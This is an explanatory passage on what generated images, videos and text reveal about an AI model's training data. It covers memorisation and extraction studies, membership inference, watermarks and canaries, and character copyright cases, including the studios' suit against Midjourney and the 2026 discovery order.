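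These results are much stronger evidence than a recognisable Mario. Marcus and Southen conclude that Midjourney almost certainly trained on copyrighted material, though they say they don't know whether the company had licensed it. Their conclusion is well supported, but the article doesn't establish whether Midjourney trained on whole films, because it doesn't report where else each matching frame had appeared.

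Many of the film frames that Midjourney copied may well have appeared in a lot of places. Most of the pictures that Carlini's team extracted from Stable Diffusion had many copies in its training data. If Midjourney behaves similarly, the frames it copies best are the ones that trailers, reviews and fan sites have repeated most, and those are the weakest evidence that the developer had the film. A tester is also more likely to recognise a famous shot and find its match.

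The prompt "screencap" is a fan term for a captured frame, and studios rarely use it in publicity captions. Midjourney probably learned the word from fan sites and wikis, where it accompanies frames from many films. That would be direct exposure, because the frames come from the canonical source, but the developer wouldn't need a copy of any film. Some fan sites post hundreds or thousands of frames from a single film, so even an obscure frame may be online.

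One of the supposed film frames did not match a film. Marcus and Southen note that it closely resembles a photo from a shoot by Hot Toys, which makes detailed collectible figures. Near-exact copying can therefore point to a derivative picture, and a viewer who knows the film may mistake a photographed toy for a frame of it.

The article gives no success rates, which would matter a great deal if matches could arise by luck. If each prompt had a 0.001 chance of a lucky match, someone who tried a thousand prompts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. A single match would then raise the belief that the character was in the training data only from 50% to about 61%. Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks, and several frames match closely, so luck is a poor explanation for their results as a whole. But a tester who wants to make a quantitative case should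 record every prompt, including the failures.

### Video generators in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Washington Post made hundreds of videos with OpenAI's Sora to investigate its training data. Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* quotes the Post's report that Sora could closely mimic the Netflix series *Wednesday*, the game *Minecraft*, cartoon characters and the animated logos of Hollywood studios. Basic requests such as "universal studios intro" were usually enough. Gizmodo describes the *Wednesday* clip as close to the original down to the font, with a lead who looks much like the actress Jenna Ortega.

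The show's lettering is better evidence of the training source than the character's face, because fans who dress up as Wednesday Addams don't usually include it, whereas anyone who uploads a clip or trailer does. This suggests that the model learned from the show's own footage or publicity rather than from costumes, but it doesn't establish who uploaded the footage. The Post notes that people often upload material to video sites without the owner's consent. Netflix told the Post that it had not provided content to OpenAI for training, which rules out one kind of licence that the clip alone could not.

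When OpenAI released Sora 2, 404 Media, a technology news site, called it a copyright infringement machine and reported videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. In the site's view, OpenAI had trained the model on other people's work without paying for it. The videos support the claim about training, since a model that can draw SpongeBob has very probably trained on pictures of him. They are little evidence of whether OpenAI had the episodes, because clips and fan pictures of him are all over the web, and no evidence of whether it paid anyone.

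Reproducing a long continuous passage would be better evidence than any of this that a model trained on the film itself. A single frame can circulate as a press still or a fan's screenshot, but an exact ten-second sequence can only come from video. The sequence would have to be one that no trailer or popular clip includes. Current generators, however, may rarely reproduce motion that closely. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), journalists asked leading video generators for particular dances, and none of the videos showed the dance requested. Popular dances appear in a great many online videos, so if generators can't reproduce those, they will seldom reproduce a scene from an obscure film. A failure to copy the scene would therefore be very weak evidence that the film was missing from the training data, though a successful copy would be strong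 evidence that it was included.

Refusals are even weaker evidence about the training data, because a company can block a character whatever its model trained on. Gizmodo makes this point about Disney, which had opted out of having its characters appear in Sora's videos. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance after a dispute with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big Hollywood studios. In *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, the Russian games site PlayGround.ru describes a test in which the new version blocked attempts to use Hollywood characters.

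### What books show about breadth

The strongest case for identifying training data from outputs alone involves text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable language models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers, including Meta, used for training.

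The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position they took a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = P(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

Here zₜ is the token at position t. Because p is a product of 50 probabilities, it is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 tries. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

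Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 43% of the text lies in passages that the model reproduces at least half the time when given the preceding words. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and feeding the model its own output, researchers regenerated nearly the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

People quote *Harry Potter* constantly, so the model might have learned it from quotations, the textual version of indirect exposure. Cooper and colleagues had a good test of this in Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole in-copyright books. When they ran it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced text in only four small areas, including lines from the King James Bible and a famous speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and many websites repeat. The seven largest models in the study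 all reproduced the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations.

Quotations leave scattered memorised passages with long gaps between them, but Llama memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter*, including passages that nobody has a reason to quote. It could have done so without the book only if fans had posted nearly every page, and those posts would together amount to a copy. In a further test on books published in 2025, after its training data ended, Llama reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotes.

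If a model can reproduce passages from throughout a book, this shows that it trained on the whole text, but not which copy it used. The text could have come from Books3 or from a pirated copy on a website. Cooper and colleagues know that Meta used Books3 because Meta disclosed it in its papers.

The study also shows that a failed extraction proves little. Llama was trained on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta, yet less than 0.4% of the book is extractable under any of the thresholds reported for it. Most of the 200 books gave similar results. Word-for-word tests may also miss copying, since *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that models sometimes reproduce near-verbatim copies of works that testers can't extract verbatim.

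Nobody appears to have run a test of this kind on films. A researcher could take a video generator that continues uploaded clips, give it two seconds from each of 500 random moments in a film, and compare the next two seconds it generates with the real ones. The researcher would need to do the same with a film released after the generator's training, because a good model can guess some continuations without having seen the scene. For example, a person walking across a room will usually keep walking. If the matches cluster in scenes from the trailer, the pattern is like the one for *Beloved*. If they are spread evenly through the film, trailers and fan clips can't easily explain them.

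### Testing a single picture

*Membership inference* tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular picture. The simplest methods use the training error, on the theory that a model predicts the noise slightly better for pictures it has trained on. This works well for small models trained on the same pictures hundreds of times. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, tested this approach on Stable Diffusion 1.5, CommonCanvas-XL-C and a model trained on anime pictures. At settings meant to wrongly flag about 1% of pictures the model had not trained on, error-based methods caught at most 2% of the training pictures, which is close to guessing.

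Two methods that train a classifier on the model's internal signals caught more of the training pictures, but they also wrongly flagged between 10% and 43% of the others. On CommonCanvas, the better of the two caught 89% of the training photographs and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. But a classifier that used only the pictures, without the model, caught 88% and wrongly flagged 16%, because the two sets of photographs came from different collections and looked slightly different. Liang and You conclude that membership tests are not reliable enough to serve as evidence in lawsuits.

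A newer method does somewhat better and needs only the ability to enter prompts. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to reword a picture's caption in several ways, generate ten pictures from each version and compare these with the original picture. If the generator trained on the original, its outputs should stay close to it even when the wording changes.

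On four versions of Stable Diffusion, this method caught 14% to 18% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which would raise a 50% probability that a picture was in the training data to roughly 75%. The method did better on groups of pictures, ranking a set of 30 training pictures above a set of 30 others more than 95% of the time.

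Qi and colleagues also ran the method on DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and report that it beat an earlier method on all three. For these models, they labelled LAION pictures as training data and Flickr photographs from 2025 or later as non-training data. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Google trained on LAION, so they can't be sure the labels are right.

Famous characters are a particularly bad subject for these tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag pictures that merely resemble a training picture. They can identify a group of similar pictures that the model has memorised, but not which of them the developer used. Suppose Nintendo tests a Mario drawing that has never left its offices. The generator has learned to draw Mario, so its pictures will resemble the drawing however the caption is reworded,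 and the test may well report that the developer trained on it. Testing 30 such drawings doesn't help, because the same problem would affect every one.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests still won't prove a model trained on a particular work. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the work. Measuring how often that happens requires such a model, and outsiders can't build a copy of ChatGPT trained on the same data minus one book.

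One thought experiment supposes that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and might equally well have called her hero Leo Osborne. Checking whether a model finds the published text more probable than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it would not show whether the model had trained on the novels. A model that had never trained on them would still favour "Harry Potter", because the name also appears in encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages. Publishing a book changes the rest of the web, so a model can become familiar with a story without training on the book's text. The effect is probably larger for pictures, because fans who draw a character reproduce much of the studio's design.

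### Marks that fans do not copy

Better evidence would be something in the official pictures that fans have no reason to reproduce. Watermarks are an accidental example. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, claiming that the company had used 12 million of its photographs, and pointed out that early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew Getty's watermark. Nobody adds a Getty watermark to a home-made picture, so the model must have trained on Getty's files. Those files may have come from other sites, though, because people repost Getty's watermarked previews all over the web.

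Watermarks in Sora's output work the same way. In the Post's test, Sora produced the marks of TikTok and of Twitch, a site where people broadcast themselves playing games. A Twitch mark on a *Minecraft* clip suggests that OpenAI trained on players' broadcasts. These broadcasts show the game itself, so the exposure is direct, although the video came from a player rather than the game's publisher.

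Rights holders can also plant marks deliberately. Zhang and colleagues propose *canaries*, which are random additions that carry no meaning and that nobody but a crawler is likely to notice. The owner picks one canary at random from N possibilities, publishes it with the work and later checks how the model ranks it among all N. If the model never trained on the work, the chance that the real canary lands in the top k by luck is at most

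k / N

A studio could choose one of 10,000 faint patterns at random and put it into every picture it releases for a new film. If a generator later ranked that pattern first among the 10,000, the studio could conclude that the generator had trained on its pictures, with at most a 0.01% chance of a false positive. The studio knows this probability from its own random choice, so it doesn't need a comparison model trained without the pictures. Fans who draw the hero won't copy the pattern, so the test distinguishes training on the studio's files from training on fan art, which hardly any other method does.

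Such marks can't help with films already out. The pattern would have to survive resizing and compression, and the studio would need a measure for ranking patterns, such as the model's training error, which commercial services don't reveal. A faint pattern in a few dozen posters might also be too rare for a model to learn. Zhang and colleagues mention that a related technique for text works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the mark, but one film's official pictures are a tiny fraction of any web-scale collection.

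Where the dataset is public, searching it is simpler than any of these tests. Anyone with the LAION list can look for a particular frame by its URL or, after downloading the images, by a perceptual hash. A match shows that the dataset listed the frame, but not that a given model trained on it, because the link may have died or a filter may have removed the image. Outsiders can't search the training data of companies like Midjourney and OpenAI unless a court orders disclosure. OpenAI has said only that Sora was trained on "publicly available and licensed data", and publicly available video includes a lot that nobody licensed.

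### Licensed training data

The four-step argument also has a reverse version, which holds that a generator trained only on licensed pictures can't know any protected character. Tom's Hardware comes close to making this argument when it explains that Adobe can offer to protect business customers from lawsuits over its Firefly generator because all of Firefly's training data is licensed. Piltch did not test whether Firefly could draw Mario.

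CommonCanvas is a documented counterexample, since one version drew Darth Vader and four other famous characters after training on photographs whose licences did not cover the characters in them. A company that licenses every picture used to train its image network but adds a ready-made text encoder, as the CommonCanvas team did, may also bring in what the encoder learned from unlicensed web pictures.

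Phi 4 is a similar case in text. Its developer left whole in-copyright books out of the training data, but the model still reproduces the passages that websites quote.

Commercial picture libraries can also contain indirect copies. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the images Adobe used to train Firefly were AI-made, including some from Midjourney. Contributors had submitted them to Adobe's stock library, which allowed such pictures. A contributor's licence doesn't remove anything Midjourney learned from film stills, so if any of those pictures showed a hero in a familiar costume, Firefly was trained on that costume through a fully licensed file.

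The likelihood ratio applies here as well. Suppose a company says it used only licensed pictures, and its generator draws Darth Vader. The chance of the generator drawing him might be 0.6 if the statement is true, given how many ordinary photographs show him, and 0.95 if it is false. Belief in the statement should then fall from 50% to about 39%, which justifies asking questions but not calling the company a liar. A refusal to draw him is no better as evidence for the company, because a filter would produce the same refusal whatever the training data contained.

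## Indirect copying and proof of training in copyright cases

Two image generators may draw the same Darth Vader although one learned him from film stills and the other from photographs of costumes. This difference usually matters less to a court deciding whether the drawing infringes Disney's copyright than it does to a researcher, because copyright can protect a character apart from any one film, and copying a copy can infringe the original. It matters more to the court when a studio also challenges the training, because the court then needs to know what the developer copied and where it got it.

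### Copyright in a character

The US copyright statute doesn't mention characters, but courts have protected many of them, including Godzilla, E.T. and James Bond. In *The Character Without an Author*, the lawyer Adrian Vallens (2026) sets out the test typically applied by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The court found that the Batmobile met this test, but in 2025 it held that "Eleanor", the Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, did not. It reasoned that the car had no personality, kept changing in colour and condition, and resembled the sports cars in many other action films.

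A fixed, distinctive look also makes a character easy for a generator to learn, because the look stays recognizable when many pictures are averaged. So if a model reliably draws a character from its name alone, a US court would probably protect that character, unless its copyright has expired or nobody owns it, as with Santa Claus.

Licences can cover the character too. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, the licence Disney and OpenAI announced in December 2025 covered certain characters and associated elements such as costumes, props and vehicles.

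Copyright protects the way an artist has drawn a character but not the idea behind it. Judge Woolsey made this distinction in *Fleischer Studios v. Ralph A. Freundlich, Inc.* (1934), but still ruled for the owners of the Betty Boop cartoons against a doll maker. A plumber in a video game is only an idea, while Mario's particular face, cap and overalls are Nintendo's expression of it. A generator can learn that expression from a fan drawing as well as it can from a screenshot, if the drawing keeps enough of it.

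### Popeye and copies of copies

The closest precedent for indirect exposure is a British case about toys. King Features Syndicate owned the copyright in the *Popeye* comic drawings, and its licensees made Popeye dolls and brooches. O. & M. Kleeman sold unlicensed copies of these. In 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a three-dimensional copy of a licensed toy infringed the copyright in the drawing on which the toy was based. In a later House of Lords case, *British Leyland Motor Corp & Ors v Armstrong Patents Company Ltd* (1986), Lord Bridge called the decision an important landmark.

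The trial judge had faced a problem also found in data attribution. King Features relied on 55 drawings out of many thousands, and the toys might have been copied from any of the others. According to a summary of the first judgment in *King Features Syndicate Inc v O and M Kleeman Ltd*, the judge accepted that the 55 included the earliest drawings, from which all the later ones derived. Anyone who copied a later Popeye had therefore indirectly copied one or more of the 55, and nobody needed to identify which drawing the toymaker had used. So the redundancy that defeats attribution methods doesn't help a defendant in court.

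The owner must still base the claim on a particular work. In *IPC Media v Highbury* (2004), a dispute between magazine publishers, the High Court judge cited the Popeye case and stressed that the owner of many similar works must prove the copying of at least one. The owner can do this by persuading the court that the copier used the works in the claim, directly or indirectly, or that those works substantially reproduce the earliest one copied.

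In the British Leyland case, Armstrong made replacement exhaust pipes by copying the car maker's pipes, without seeing its drawings. Most of the judges held that this was still indirect copying of the drawings. Armstrong won anyway, because the House of Lords decided that car owners were entitled to a free market in spare parts. A separate rule can excuse indirect copying, and American AI developers hope fair use will do roughly the same for them.

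Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers both direct and indirect copying, and makes it "immaterial whether any intervening acts themselves infringe copyright". A generator that draws Spider-Man can therefore infringe even if it learned the character from licensed toys and lawful parodies. US law supports the same conclusion, since the copyright in a new version of a work covers only what the new author added and doesn't affect the rights in the original.

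Longer chains of copying tend to lose more of the original. A photograph of a good Spider-Man costume preserves most of the design, while a photograph of a child in a headband with two round ears shows very little of Mickey Mouse. Judges compare the final picture with the protected character, so the number of intermediate copies matters only to the extent that copying lost parts of the original.

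### Access and independent creation

As Lord Bridge explained, copyright protects its owner only against copying. Unlike a registered design, it gives no monopoly over a shape, so someone who arrives at the same drawing without copying has a defence known as *independent creation*.

Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so US courts let them prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the works are similar in ways that suggest copying. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work, which a plaintiff can establish by showing that it circulated widely. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that the singer Michael Bolton had copied an Isley Brothers song from the 1960s. The jury could infer access from radio and television play, and Bolton need not have remembered hearing the song, because subconscious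 copying counts. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the same court noted that access was becoming a less meaningful test because almost everything is online. It also abandoned an older rule that let plaintiffs with strong evidence of access show less similarity.

A famous character in a web-trained generator easily satisfies this test. A plaintiff complaining about the output doesn't have to prove that the model was trained on the film if it learned from fans' pictures that reproduce the studio's design. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about CommonCanvas, whose training process had access to images containing information about Mickey Mouse, though not to unlicensed copies of Disney's own images.

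The inference of training is weaker for obscure characters. If a small publisher's hero appears in only thirty pictures online, a court has little reason to assume that an image generator trained on any of them. The plaintiff would then need a very close match in the output or access to the training data.

### Retraining as a defence

A developer might try to prove independent creation by retraining the model without the plaintiff's works and showing that the new model still produces much the same image. The developer could then argue that the plaintiff's works can't have caused the output.

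Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The retrained model may still have learned from copies and derivative works that the developer left in the data. Write D for the training set, W for the plaintiff's own pictures and W′ for all the pictures that other people based on them. The defence compares

D with D ∖ W

but only a comparison of

D with D ∖ (W ∪ W′)

can show what the model would have drawn had it never met the character in any form.

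The narrower test can be badly misleading. Consider the invented hero from the discussion of deduplication, who has 40 official pictures and 80,000 derivative ones. Removing the 40 official pictures changes almost nothing, so the developer passes, even though all 80,000 remaining pictures depict the studio's character. The test gets easier to pass as the model's exposure to a character becomes more indirect.

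The argument works better when the remaining pictures are independent of the plaintiff's. Suppose a photographer claims that a generator has copied a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. If the model still produces a similar view after the developer removes that photograph and its duplicates, thousands of other people's photographs of the bridge are a good explanation, because those photographers copied nothing from the plaintiff. Pictures of Pikachu, by contrast, all derive from one design.

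A developer could fix the test by removing W′ as well, but for a famous character that would require a nearly perfect detector. The developer would also need to replace the text encoder if its training data had included the character. A surviving likeness would be decent evidence of independent creation only after these changes.

The plaintiff's mirror-image experiment, in which a studio tries to show that the output changes when its works are left out of training, has problems too. Outputs also vary between training runs on identical data, so the studio would need several runs with its works and several without, and would have to compare how often the character appears instead of comparing single pictures. With a commercial model, usually only the developer could afford to run this.

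### Ultraman in China

Chinese courts have already ruled on generated characters without settling how the models learned them. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, on request. It found that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character, and awarded the holder of the Chinese rights 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The court accepted that the company could have had access to Ultraman because the character was well known and available on major video sites, and the company offered no evidence to the contrary.

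This applies the inference from wide circulation to a generator, but it fits the facts awkwardly. The company had bought its drawing function from another firm and had not trained the model, so its own access to *Ultraman* is weak evidence of what the model learned from. The court refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data because the company had not done the training. It could still find infringement from the pictures on the website alone.

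In a second case, before the Hangzhou Internet Court, users of a platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models that other users could run. The court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in December 2024. It was clear how the models had learned Ultraman, because users had supplied the pictures.

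### The studios against Midjourney

The largest American case about generated characters, against Midjourney, may be the first to produce a full record of the training data. Disney and Universal sued the company in California on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued that September. The two sides later agreed to merge the suits (*Joint Stipulation to Consolidate Cases*, 2025). Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that the studios' characters include Superman, Scooby-Doo, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader.

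The studios complain about both training and outputs, but their emphasis on outputs sets these suits apart from most earlier ones against AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). They also rely largely on outputs to support the training claim. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the studios argue that there is "no question" that Midjourney copied their works for training, because it could not otherwise run a "virtual vending machine" for infringing pictures. Such outputs are strong evidence that Midjourney trained on pictures of the characters, but not that it trained on the films.

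According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the studios also argue that even if the court decides that Midjourney's subscribers are the ones who infringe, Midjourney is liable because it can exclude copyrighted works from its training data and control its subscribers' prompts. But excluding the studios' own films would probably not have stopped the model from drawing Darth Vader. Midjourney would also have had to exclude fan art and pictures of costumes, or block the character in the outputs.

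Midjourney's main defence is fair use, the US exception under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. Grant reports that Midjourney also wants to show that the studios themselves train AI on other people's works, which it says would be powerful evidence that the industry considers the practice fair. A developer can plead fair use without disputing the copying, so the court could decide the whole case without determining how the model learned the characters. It might also treat training and outputs differently. Bogen and colleagues expect courts to be less willing to excuse an output that closely resembles a protected work, unless it is parody or commentary.

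The rulings on evidence so far affect what either side can prove. According to the legal blog post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios agreed to identify the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints but do not have to hand over prompts whose output they did not use. Without those prompts, nobody can calculate how often the studios' prompting succeeded.

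A random sample of ordinary users' pictures would be better evidence of how often characters appear. The lawyer Kelly Twigger describes a protocol for drawing one in her podcast on electronic evidence, *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger*. The company lists every eligible prompt with its hash. The other side can then recompute the hashes and rerun the draw to check that nobody picked the sample by hand.

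### The order of 29 September 2026

Outsiders know little about what Midjourney trains on. In the Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, the company got no credit for disclosing how it acquires data. In its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a statement under a California law, Midjourney says it chooses data that can teach a model visual patterns and artistic styles. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the European Union, gives the amount of text only as less than a billion tokens. These disclosures are too broad to show how many images of Darth Vader were in the training data.

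The studios' lawyers are due to see far more evidence. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved terms agreed between the studios and Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises them from the court document. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the image and video data used to train its image models from v4 to v8 and its video model. It must then copy all of this data, with captions, metadata and any embeddings it has kept, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath.

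The order stems from Midjourney's choice in November 2025 to answer written questions by producing its records, as a federal rule allows. According to PayAuthors, complying with the order will satisfy the company's duty to produce the datasets.

Artists suing Midjourney in a separate case got access to less training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) required the company to produce only datasets that came from LAION. By January 2026, Midjourney reported that it had substantially finished handing over the relevant training data, on hard drives and through Google's cloud, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026). Those datasets could show which LAION pictures of a character Midjourney used, but not how many it collected elsewhere.

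With the full data, the studios' experts could settle several questions that outputs leave open.

| Question | Evidence from outputs | Evidence from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Did Midjourney train on pictures of Yoda? | Very probable if it draws him from his name alone | A direct answer, with a count |
| Were they stills, fan art or toys? | Very little, unless an output copies a particular picture | The share of each kind |
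| Did it train on a whole film? | Weak without long copied passages | Whether frames or clips run from the first scene to the last |
| Where did the copies come from? | Occasional clues, such as watermarks | Web addresses or file names, if the metadata include them |
| Which pictures taught the model Yoda? | None | None without the model or further training runs |

Once the experts had found the pictures, counting how many there were of each kind would take little work. If they drew 400 pictures of Yoda at random and sorted them by hand, they would know the share of derivative pictures to within about five percentage points. Finding the pictures is harder, and the experts would want to search by image as well as by caption. The embeddings would help with that.

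The count would also depend on whether the experts sampled the data before or after deduplication, which can greatly reduce the official share. The experts also couldn't tell from the dataset how often training used each picture, because that depends on the developer's settings. If Midjourney used a text encoder from another company, the data used to train that encoder might also be missing.

The source of the copies could affect the fair use defence. In June 2025, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. If metadata showed that Midjourney had taken entire films from pirate sites, the studios could make a similar argument. That argument would be weaker for stills from fan wikis and would barely apply to snapshots of toys.

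In the litigation over outputs, Midjourney asked the court in July 2026 to reject the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court decision in favour of the internet provider Cox. The studios opposed the motion in August, arguing that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. The motion was still pending in mid-October.

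The order gives the data to the studios' lawyers and experts, so researchers may have to wait for an expert report or a trial to learn what share of the pictures were derivative. The studios have little reason to publish a count showing that most of the Yoda pictures were made by fans, although Midjourney might want to use one as evidence. A settlement could keep the numbers private permanently.
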